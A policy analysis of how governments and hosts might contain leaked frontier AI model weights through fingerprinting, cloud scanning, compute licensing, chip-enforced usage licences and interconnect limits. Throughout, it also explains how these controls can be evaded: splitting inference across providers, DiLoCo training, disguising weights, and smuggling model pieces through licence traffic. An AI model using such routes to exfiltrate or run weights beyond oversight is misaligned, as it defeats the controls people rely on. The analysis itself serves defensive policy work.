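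A fingerprint in *modelDNA* is only about 1.5 MB, so a developer could give one to the main hosts in advance without trusting them with the weights. The hosts could then start checking new uploads within minutes of a leak.

Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to remove a fingerprint. *FNF* (2026), which compares patterns of activity inside models, still found a clear match after someone had fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 700 billion tokens. The same amount of training on the trillion-parameter model would cost about $10 million at the August rent. Deliberately disguising the model would cost less. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that mathematically rearranging the weights can defeat three of their four measures, and that their tool cannot match a model to its parent if someone has added layers.

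People can also use fingerprints to make false accusations. *SELF* (2025) warns that a malicious accuser could exploit one earlier method by choosing inputs that made unrelated models look alike. A host should therefore run the test itself, using a published method, before acting on a competitor's complaint.

If a suspect model is available only as a hosted service, investigators have to compare its answers with the original model's. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes prompts that make the original model choose between two randomly selected tokens. Investigators can then check whether the suspect makes the same choices. The paper reports a high detection rate and a false-alarm rate close to zero. The method could help a developer investigate a company that seems to be selling access to a stolen model.

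### What a cloud company can see

When a customer rents a server and installs its own software, the cloud company normally sees the account, the payment details, the type of server and how long it runs. It can also measure network traffic, storage and electricity use. It might notice that someone had downloaded 500 GB and then kept eight GPUs busy for a month, but it couldn't tell from this data whether the customer was running a leaked model or a lawful open-weight model of the same size.

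Looking at the model itself would require much more access. A cloud company could scan stored files, but customers often encrypt them with their own keys. It could install monitoring software on each server, but Amazon says it has designed its current servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' memory. Nvidia's H100 and later GPUs can also run in a trusted execution environment, which is meant to prevent the cloud company from reading the data being processed. To scan everything, a government would have to restrict security features that hospitals and banks rely on, or have chips built to recognize the model.

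Scanning is more practical when the cloud company runs the model for the customer. The customer uploads the weights and the company's software loads them, so the company could check their fingerprint at that point. A thief would probably avoid such a service and rent an ordinary server, but a careless business might not. Identity checks on people who rent large numbers of GPUs would be a separate safeguard.

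General scanning would greatly reduce customers' trust in cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models, so their customers would be letting a competitor inspect their most valuable files. Even a fingerprint could reveal which open model a start-up had secretly built its product on. Foreign customers would also worry that the US government might later use the same system to look for something else.

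Apple met a similar objection in 2021, when it proposed checking customers' photos against hashes of known child abuse images before they reached its cloud storage. Critics feared that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. Scanning for leaked models would be harder to justify, since most people find them much less objectionable than abuse images.

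Existing law would also make it harder to require clouds to search for copies. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images they find but does not require them to search for them. If Congress ordered clouds to search every customer's files for leaked models, courts might treat this as a government search, which normally requires a warrant. The EU's Digital Services Act rules out any general duty to monitor what users store.

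### Whether incomplete removal is worthwhile

Supporters of removal argue that most people will not go looking for a model that has disappeared from the usual websites. Some evidence supports this, mainly from people with a name and reputation to protect. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* describes how Heretic, a project that strips safeguards from models, removed its modified versions of Meta's Llama models after receiving the notice. In 2023 the academic team behind Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, initially published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, to avoid distributing LLaMA itself. But this also shows the limits of deterrence, because anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could add the two files together and run Vicuna.

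Deterrence also depends on hosts being consistent. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that Hugging Face had removed a model advertised for cyberattacks in October but left up similar ones, including others from the same user. In July the site had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for hacking, but a model without safeguards may not be designed for any particular use. A leaked model would be easier to define, because the host would only have to determine where it came from.

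Sceptics correctly point out that removal, like a ban on possession, has least effect on the most dangerous people. An intelligence service that stole the weights already has them, and a criminal group needs only one working torrent. But removal can still make the weights harder for other people to get. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, distinguishes between determined criminals, who can remove a model's safeguards themselves, and the much larger number of people who benefit when someone else distributes the result.

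The value of removing copies depends on the danger the model poses. If a leaked model mainly helps unskilled people commit fraud or simple cyberattacks, keeping it off popular sites could prevent a good deal of harm. If one skilled group could use it to cause a catastrophe, removal would offer little protection. Either way, removing copies from the main hosts is worth attempting because it takes little effort. Scanning every cloud customer's files is much harder to justify, since it would intrude on everyone and a thief could evade detection by encrypting the weights.

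## Licensing and registering computing power

A government that can't find a leaked file could try to control the machines that run it, since large stocks of GPUs are far easier to find than a copy on a portable drive. But nearly all existing and proposed rules on computing power deal with training, which takes tens of thousands of GPUs, while a leaked model can run on eight.

### Permits for training runs, data centres and chips

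For a training run, the developer would apply for a permit before using more than a set number of FLOP. Officials would check the planned number of parameters and training tokens, which together give the FLOP, and could refuse a developer with poor security. Cloud companies' billing records would help reveal unlicensed runs, because they show how many GPUs each customer used and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as already usable but notes that they miss companies with their own chips. Few developers would need this kind of permit, but a slow decision would be costly, because the 35,000 GPUs in the earlier example rent for about $2.8 million a day even when idle.

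A data centre's operator would apply for the licence. Officials would check the number of chips, the speed of the network between them, the building's security and the operator's customer records. Including cooling, 35,000 H100 chips draw about 50 megawatts, as much as 40,000 American homes, so an unlicensed site of that size is hard to hide. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from weather simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often relying on it would raise false alarms. Adding network and chip-activity data helps. Software that used such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Honest operators would have to accept inspections and let officials see who their customers are.

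Chip owners would register each chip's serial number and location and report every sale. Officials could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records and send inspectors to count the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of this kind. Declarations would have to be compulsory, because public information is incomplete even for the largest owners. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey based on public records, accounted for only 14% to 25% of the chips that Microsoft reportedly owned. The rules would also apply to much smaller organisations, such as a university that buys a second-hand server or a company that throws away broken GPUs.

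### What the law has required so far

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The trillion-parameter model, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is at twelve times that threshold. Its developer would not need a permit, but would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duty to prevent theft is the most relevant to leaks, because it applies while the developer still has the only copies. The Commission relies on developers to report their own training compute, and Ansari points out that no government has an independent technical way to check such figures.

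President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Owners had to report computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second (equivalent to about 100,000 H100s) and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order showed such reporting to be workable, but it lasted only 15 months and nobody tested how well it would catch a company that lied.

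The 2023 order also sought identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when Trump revoked the order. A narrower rule appeared in the Federal Register in January 2026. Companies that apply under it to export advanced chips must show that the recipient screens its remote users. They must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are there.

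Identity checks could go further without revealing what customers are doing. Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which cloud companies would count each customer's GPU-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a training threshold. This suits training, which involves large customers and long jobs. But if the warning came at 1% of the 83 million GPU-hours in the example training run, someone renting one eight-GPU server to run a leaked model wouldn't trigger it for about twelve years.

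Checking the identity of everyone who rents a server would be more useful after a leak. If investigators traced a cyberattack to a rented machine, the cloud company could tell them who had paid for the machine. Banks already do similar checks, and most businesses could easily supply the documents, but criminals could use front companies or stolen identities, as they do with banks. Checking people who only send questions to a hosted model would be harder. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that these requests are small, numerous and often automated, and that monitoring them intrudes much more on users' privacy.

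### The November 2026 rule on remote use

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require export licences for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely. Exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned business anywhere in the world (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But since 2009 BIS had treated the sale of computing capacity as outside export controls, so the same business could rent the chips. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, used GPUs in a Norwegian data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

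The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway, at about 36,000 TPP each, would total 72 million, six times the threshold.

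Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. To comply, an operator has to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, and honest customers will have to supply proof of ownership.

BIS issued a rule without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The rule regulates the chip itself, which avoids the question of whether renting out a chip is an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

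A Chinese company with a leaked model could still rent 94 eight-GPU H100 servers, or 752 GPUs, and stay below the threshold. At the speeds estimated earlier, these could run about 3,000 agents at once, and a second data centre with no link to the first could run another 3,000. The rule does not apply to a criminal group or company with no ties to the listed countries. The rule is a sensible way to limit large-scale use by one group of companies, but it was not designed to contain a leak.

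The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the export category for closed weights. This ended lawyers' disagreement over whether 4E091 still existed.

### The treaty drafted at MIRI

The strictest detailed proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believe that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the computation used for the trillion-parameter model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers would have to show officials all their training code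 and data.

The treaty also covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more than the 1,280 GB of memory those chips have in total. Chips in the same building count together, as do chips joined by a fast network. Within 120 days, governments would have to register these clusters and bring them into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could not move chips without approval, which governments would have to request 14 days in advance.

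Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one by accident. It would also need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes secret training at the banned scale impractical. A third reason is that smaller clusters are harder to find. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably manageable, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. Officials would search sales and financial records, interview technicians who build data centres, and send the police to investigate suspected concealment.

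The limits would affect people with no interest in advanced AI. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a shared system for humanities scholars in Austria. Its main site, in Graz, has twelve H200s with 1,692 GB of memory in total, enough to require registration even without its eight smaller GPUs. Under the treaty, the university might have to move the chips to a larger data centre and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too onerous, since many organisations already rent computing power that way. Their argument holds for much research, but some institutions buy their own servers because they hold confidential records or want to avoid rising rental prices.

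Even if every country signed the treaty, it would not stop people from running models that already exist, including one that had just leaked. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't prevent people from using weights that are already public, and they aim only to stop large modifications. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, who also helped write the treaty, explains that containing a dangerous model after a leak would mean monitoring even small clusters. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult and concludes that governments should instead prevent such models from being trained.

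### Lowering the threshold to one server

If a government required a permit for every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer of the trillion-parameter model would need one, but someone who ran a leaked copy would not, because running a model is not training.

Counting inference towards the threshold would hardly help. An H100 server at full capacity performs about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so it would take 400 years to reach 10²⁶. One person generating fifty tokens a second would need three years of continuous use to reach even 10²², the lowest threshold in the treaty.

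A limit on chips works better because the model needs the same amount of memory no matter how little the person uses it. The table compares the main hardware thresholds with the smallest server described earlier.

| Rule or machine | Threshold or size | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| US cluster reporting, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 |
| US remote-use rule, 2026 | 12 million TPP | 758 |
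| MIRI treaty | 16 H100s or 1,280 GB | 16 |
| Server for a 4-bit leaked copy | 640 GB | 8 |

Even the treaty's limit is too high to cover a single H100 or H200 server. The H200 server has 1,128 GB of memory, enough to hold the more accurate 8-bit version. The treaty would cover a B200 server, which has 1,536 GB. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to fall to eight H100s, but a server with exactly eight would still be exempt because the treaty covers only clusters above the limit.

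The government could require a permit for any machine or cluster with more than 500 GB of GPU memory, which would cover the H100 server. Most research universities would then need a permit. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) lists between 38 and 490 GPUs at each of eight universities and the national science agency. Some of these GPUs are old and have little memory, but all nine institutions would almost certainly exceed 500 GB.

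There is no register of small GPU owners, so an estimate for the United States has to rest on assumptions:

- **Universities:** about 190 have the highest level of research activity and another 140 the next highest. If all of the first group and half of the second own enough GPUs, about 260 need permits.
- **Hospitals:** there are about 6,000. If 5% own enough GPUs, 300 need permits.
- **Firms:** about 20,000 have at least 500 employees. If one in ten owns enough GPUs, 2,000 need permits. Smaller technology and engineering companies might add 1,000.

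This gives about 3,500 permit holders, compared with perhaps a few dozen for frontier training. The percentages are guesses, and the true number could easily be 1,000 or 10,000.

An agency could manage that many permits. American regulators already oversee more than 15,000 licences for radioactive materials, many of which belong to hospitals and universities. If two inspectors spent two days a year with each of 3,500 owners, the agency would need about 65 inspectors.

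The greater problem is that a permit would show who owns a suitable server but not which model it runs. A graduate student could load the leaked model onto a registered university server, and an inspector would have to search the drives to find it. The register would still make owners more careful and give police a list of places to look. But a criminal could buy a used server privately, or rent one for $27 an hour. To control rentals, the government would have to license them too, which would add many start-ups, students and hobbyists to the number needing permits.

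A limit of 500 GB might not stay low enough either. Storing each weight in 3 bits instead of 4 would shrink the model to 375 GB, though it would reduce its quality somewhat further. Apple has sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory that its graphics processor can use. An ordinary server with no GPUs can also hold the 4-bit file. If the model used only 30 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, the server would have to read 15 GB per token. At 300 GB per second, it could produce up to 20 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person, so the government would have to license ordinary servers as well.

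Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies instead. This would slow the spread of unregistered servers while letting hospitals and universities keep using AI. But it wouldn't affect servers that small buyers already own, and cloud companies usually can't see which model a customer has installed. It would also give more business to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with some of the customers who would have to rent from them.

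### Ways around the thresholds

A customer who wants to stay below a threshold can split the work among several cloud companies. Governments could have the companies report large customers' GPU-hours to one agency, which would add them up. This could work reasonably well for training, because GPUs that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data. That is harder across distant sites, although developers are getting better at it. Inference is much easier to split because each server can run its own copy of the model without contacting the others. A group could spread 300 servers across 30 companies with almost no loss of efficiency. To detect this, the agency would need reports on customers who rent only a few servers, and would have to trace the people behind each account.

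Fine-tuning presents a similar problem. The fine-tuning run in the earlier example, which is large enough to remove a model's safeguards, took 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the treaty's lowest threshold. The treaty bans further training above 10²³ FLOP on existing models. European Commission guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a new model if it modifies one using more than a third of the original training computation. These rules could catch a company that makes a leaked model substantially more capable, but not someone who only wants it to stop refusing requests. Thresholds low enough to catch that person would also cover much ordinary research.

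Distillation can also produce a strong model with relatively little computation. Suppose a company uses the trillion-parameter model to write 100 billion tokens of answers, then trains a model with 100 billion parameters on them. Writing the answers takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP and training takes 6 × 10²². A regulator could count both, since the new model depends on both, but the total of 2.6 × 10²³ would still be about one fortieth of the EU threshold. The treaty would require approval for the training, but 16 unregistered H100s could do both steps in a little over six months. Controlling access to the original model is therefore more useful here than counting FLOP exactly, but a leak removes that control.

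Developers can also make a model more capable by using more computation after training, for instance by letting it reason for longer or choosing the best of many attempts. Ansari argues in *Beyond Training* that extra inference might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match one trained with 10²⁶. The EU threshold, the 2023 US order and Britain's voluntary approach don't account for inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of a model's capability, but a regulator can't know during training how much computation users will later spend on each question.

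Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring. This is plausible for a weak model that needs enormous numbers of attempts to do anything dangerous. It is less reassuring for a leaked frontier model, because in about a week one H100 server could make 1,000 attempts at a million-token task.

Thresholds also lose accuracy as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would then need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the slowest rate, or just over one year at the fastest. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise the thresholds regularly, using tests of what new models can do. The EU lets the Commission change its threshold without new legislation,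 but Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ because frontier models now use so much more computation. Raising it would spare less advanced developers some paperwork, but it would also exempt increasingly capable models if training methods keep improving.

Ansari still considers training FLOP thresholds useful as a first screen, and that seems right. They identify the few companies whose weights are most worth stealing, and a government can require strong security from those companies before a leak. They are much less useful for finding the people who run a stolen copy.

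## Usage limits enforced by the chip

Requiring permits for servers works only if someone checks for them. Several researchers have proposed building that check into AI chips, so that a chip slows down or stops when its permit runs out. This could make stolen and smuggled chips nearly worthless and interrupt a long training run. It would do much less to stop someone from running a leaked model, because a usage limit high enough for most legitimate customers is also high enough to run the model.

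### How a chip usage licence works

A chip usage licence is a small, digitally signed file. Two American think tanks proposed the idea in early 2024, calling it "offline licensing" because a chip can check the file without an internet connection. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) then worked out a simple version that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update.

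In Petrie's design, an owner sends the regulator the ID numbers of its chips, by email if necessary. If the regulator approves, it writes a licence for each chip, containing the chip's ID, a serial number and a usage allowance, and signs each one with its secret key. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last a little over six days.

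When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence and makes four checks. The chip ID must match, the serial number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be a sensible number, and the signature must match the regulator's public key, which is built into the firmware. If any check fails, the chip does no work until it receives a valid licence. If all four pass, the firmware permanently records the serial number, adds the allowance to a counter, and lets the chip run. The counter falls with every cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and the firmware looks for another licence.

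The chip ID prevents an owner from using one licence on multiple chips, and the serial number prevents them from using it twice on the same chip. The manufacturer's signature on the firmware keeps the owner from installing a version without the counter. The chip also needs rollback protection, a permanent record of the oldest firmware version it may load, to keep the owner from reinstalling an older version.

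Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 already verifies its firmware and has rollback protection. It is less clear how much permanent memory the chip has left for recording used licences, though Petrie guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If a chip had 100 bits to spare and each licence used one, every licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. Licences that long would be convenient for honest owners, but they would also let a thief use the chip for longer. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts, and the regulator could sign a licence that works only with that number.

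Petrie counts cycles because every AI chip can already do so. But a cycle count measures running time rather than the amount of computation, so a GPU answering one person's questions uses up its allowance as fast as one training a model at full load. A regulator could count FLOP instead. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory use and power, but engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

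These licences are mainly meant to stop smuggling. Foster (2025), a member of Congress, argued in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* for time-limited licences and for circuits that prove where a chip is. Anyone who bought a smuggled chip would have to apply to the regulator for a licence, or the chip would stop working within days.

### Slowing, stopping or supervising the chip

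Designs differ in what happens when a licence runs out. In the version by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the think tank RAND, an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari. That presumably leaves the owner enough speed to test the chip and install a new licence.

The limit also leaves enough computing power to run a leaked model slowly. At 1% of its arithmetic speed, a busy eight-GPU H100 server could still produce about 16 tokens a second from the trillion-parameter model, down from 1,600. That is still faster than most people read. If the limit also slowed the memory to 1%, someone using the server alone would get one token every two seconds, or about 43,000 a day. That is too slow for conversation, but the model could still work on tasks overnight.

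*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes stopping the chip entirely, using thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and has an allowance of how many times that operation can run. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops the operation. To increase the allowance, the block generates a random number, the licensing authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature. A stolen chip would therefore stop when its allowance ran out, even in a shielded room where an "off" signal might not reach it.

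An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits around them. In the earlier firmware design, one successful attack on the licence check would be enough.

Petrie estimates that the blocks would take up very little space. The signature check needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block:

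10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5%

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the share of transistors, which Petrie treats as the share of area. The area would also depend on how tightly engineers could pack the blocks and on the wiring that carries licences to them. Even if the blocks took up four times as much room as Petrie expects, they would fill only 2% of the chip, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

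The data that leaves the chip could be a bigger concern. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per renewal, but 10,000 blocks that each send a 16-byte random number would produce 160 kilobytes. At two renewals a day, 35,000 chips would send out 11 GB a day. A saboteur who had tampered with the chips' design could in principle replace the random numbers with encrypted pieces of a model, and smuggle out a 500 GB model in about six weeks. A data centre with no internet connection would have good reason to inspect this traffic, but the encrypted pieces would be hard to distinguish from random numbers.

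Petrie's stated goal is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips. The design could meet that goal even if a well-equipped laboratory unlocked a few chips by hand, but someone who wanted to run a leaked model would need to unlock only eight.

The most ambitious design adds a second processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes sealing one or more AI chips in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which monitors the chips and can enforce rules about what they do. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys inside and could also blow microscopic fuses on the AI chip to disable it permanently. This circuit has no connection to the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

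A guarantee processor could also track computation across chips, which a simple counter on each chip can't do. With only a limit on each chip, an owner could get around it by splitting a training run among more chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe how guarantee processors could prevent this by attaching to each intermediate result a receipt for the computation that went into it. The next processor would add its own work to the total, so by the end of training the receipts would show how many FLOP had gone into the finished weights, however many chips had shared the work. The receipts would reveal little about inference, because each answer is a separate small job.

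Ansari points out that one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks spread across a chip, but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much an AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a second processor.

Experience with other security hardware is discouraging. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a specialist who said that security researchers had broken every hardware security module, a device built to protect keys, that they had got hold of. CNAS (2024), another think tank, suggests starting with chips that reveal tampering but don't prevent it, which could be enough where inspectors visit occasionally. That would suit a registered data centre, but inspectors would not know to visit a secret server.

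### How many tokens an allowance permits

Suppose a regulator wants to block training runs like the one in the earlier example, which used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 35,000 GPUs over 100 days, or about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per GPU. If the regulator limited each GPU to a tenth of that amount, 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, every 100 days, the training run would stall after ten days.

Someone with a leaked copy of the finished model and eight GPUs could do a great deal with the same allowance:

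8 × 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP ÷ 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token ≈ 1.4 billion tokens

The allowance of about 1.4 billion tokens is enough for 1.4 million answers of 1,000 tokens, or 1,400 long agent tasks of a million tokens each. Spread over 100 days, it is about 160 tokens a second. That is three times as many as the server can produce for one person working alone, so that person would never notice the limit. If the model used only 30 billion of its parameters for each token, the allowance would cover about 46 billion tokens.

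The regulator could lower the allowance, but this would harm legitimate customers first. One person with the server to themselves needs only about 3% of its arithmetic capacity. An allowance of 0.1% would limit that person to about 137 answers of 1,000 tokens a day, but it would also limit every hospital, university and company to 2.4 hours of full-speed work per GPU in 100 days.

The limit would not reliably prevent training either. A developer with ten times as many GPUs could finish the run within each chip's allowance, unless the chips also kept receipts of their work or the regulator added up each owner's licences.

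Counting cycles instead of FLOP would limit inference more tightly, because the allowance would run down even while the chip's arithmetic units were idle. Even so, a server with eight H100s, each holding one of Petrie's example licences, could generate nearly 28 million tokens for a single user before the licences ran out, or almost 900 million if many users or agents kept it busy.

An inference budget makes more sense for a service with a known operator. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a scheme in which people affected by an AI agent commit limited funds to letting it run or to stopping it. The formula gives more weight to broad support than to a few large contributions. If enough people support the agent, it receives a signed licence for a certain amount of computation, up to a ceiling based on safety tests. The paper excludes catastrophic or irreversible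 harm from its scope. The scheme also needs an operator who agrees to take part or can be legally compelled to, and someone with a stolen copy is unlikely to meet either condition.

A regulator can stop inference on a chip by refusing to renew its licence, but it must first know which chips to refuse, and a counter records only how much a chip has worked. An investigator who traced a cyberattack to a registered server could ask the regulator to stop renewing its licences, and the server would shut down within days even if the owner had moved it. If investigators didn't know which chips were running the model, the regulator would have to cut off all of them or none. Cutting off all of them would stop the leaked model, but also most lawful AI services.

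### Limits on links between chips

Regulators could also limit how fast chips communicate. In ordinary training, groups of GPUs share their updates after every step, but separate copies of a finished model can run independently. Such a limit could therefore hinder large-scale training while barely affecting inference.

Under RAND's "fixed set" approach, a chip could exchange data at full speed with a small group of approved chips, but only slowly with others. According to Ansari, the US Commerce Department asked for comments on a similar idea with a limit of 1 GB per second outside the group. No chip has such a limit built in yet, but a data centre could impose one with its network equipment.

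Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested whether limiting the data sent between servers could hinder training but still allow inference. They used two servers with two older Nvidia GPUs each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB a second between the servers. Answering text questions used about 10 KB a second, and generating images peaked at around 700 KB a second. A limit of 1 MB a second would have allowed all the inference they tried and made the training impractically slow.

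They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a method that lets each group of GPUs train on its own for hundreds of steps before the groups average their results. Synchronising the servers every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the bursts of traffic still reached 150 to 200 MB a second and easily triggered the alarm.

The test was small, and the monitoring software ran on the machines it monitored. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an owner could easily falsify its reports. They recommend more secure versions and tests on larger clusters.

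The right limit also depends on how the developer trains the model. Suppose several groups of GPUs each train a copy of the trillion-parameter model and synchronise every 500 steps. If a step took ten seconds, they would synchronise after every 83 minutes of training. At 16 bits per weight, each group would send and receive about 2 TB each time. At 1 GB per second, the exchange would take about 33 minutes and lengthen the run by at most 40%. At 1 MB per second, it would take 23 days. The limit in the Commerce Department's request would barely restrain a developer who could make DiLoCo work at that scale, but the stricter limit would still stop the run.

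Training across distant sites keeps getting easier. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that matched ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth, and they doubt that fixed sets will be useful for long. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, 1/2,000 of the computation in the trillion-parameter example. These projects show that the method works, but not that it would work for a frontier model under a strict limit.

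Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, may be harder to block. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which are inference and need little communication. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model on computers scattered around the world. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, and they warn that their limits may not stop it. They warn that the limits may also fail to stop fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. Someone who wants to remove a leaked model's safeguards can do that kind of fine-tuning inside one server, without using any restricted link.

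Some current designs deliberately make inference easy. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the verification company Lucid Computing, proposes grouping machines into "inference pods" just large enough to run a model of a fixed maximum size efficiently, and restricting the connections between pods. This is a sensible way to check that a data centre has paused training, but a pod that can run a lawful model can also run a leaked one of the same size.

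Link limits may be more useful before a leak. At 1 MB per second, copying a 500 GB file would take almost six days, compared with less than seven minutes over an ordinary data-centre connection. That would give the developer's security staff much more time to notice a theft. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic already limits outgoing data for this reason. The limit needs an exception for loading a model onto the GPUs, and that exception would be an obvious target for thieves.

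### How Nvidia's mining limiter fared

In 2021 Nvidia put a usage limit on consumer graphics cards for commercial reasons. Cryptocurrency miners were buying so many cards that gamers could not find any. The GeForce RTX 3060, released that February, had a limiter that detected the calculations for mining Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine with graphics cards, and cut their speed by about half. Games ran normally. Nvidia said users could not remove the limiter because the driver (the software through which a computer controls the card), the firmware and the chip checked one another.

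About three weeks later, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver without the limit. It withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. Nvidia then released revised cards and extended the limiter to more powerful models. By late summer, new mining software could reach about 70% of normal speed on limited cards. In May 2022, a little over 14 months after the first limited card went on sale, independent programmers released software that restored full speed on most of them. Ethereum abandoned mining that September, and Nvidia reportedly removed the limit from its drivers the following month.

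The limiter reduced mining for a while, especially among people who did not follow the latest software. But once someone found a workaround, anyone could download it, so the average miner's skill no longer mattered. A government might still be satisfied with a year's delay if it needed the time to repair vulnerable systems.

Petrie expects a usage licence to be simpler to build than the mining limiter because it does not have to recognise what the chip is calculating. But people would have more reason to attack it, because an H100 rents for about $81 a day at the August median, whereas a limited graphics card earned a miner a few dollars a day.

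Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, compares chip licensing to copy protection on films and games. He argues that a single software flaw could unlock every chip of the same design at almost no cost, while an attack that required taking apart each chip would remain expensive. Apple's protected key store has held up fairly well on iPhones, but Rohlf expects a state to spend far more on defeating chip controls than anyone spends on unlocking phones. His argument is a reason to enforce limits in hardware rather than firmware, and Petrie's later design shifts toward hardware.

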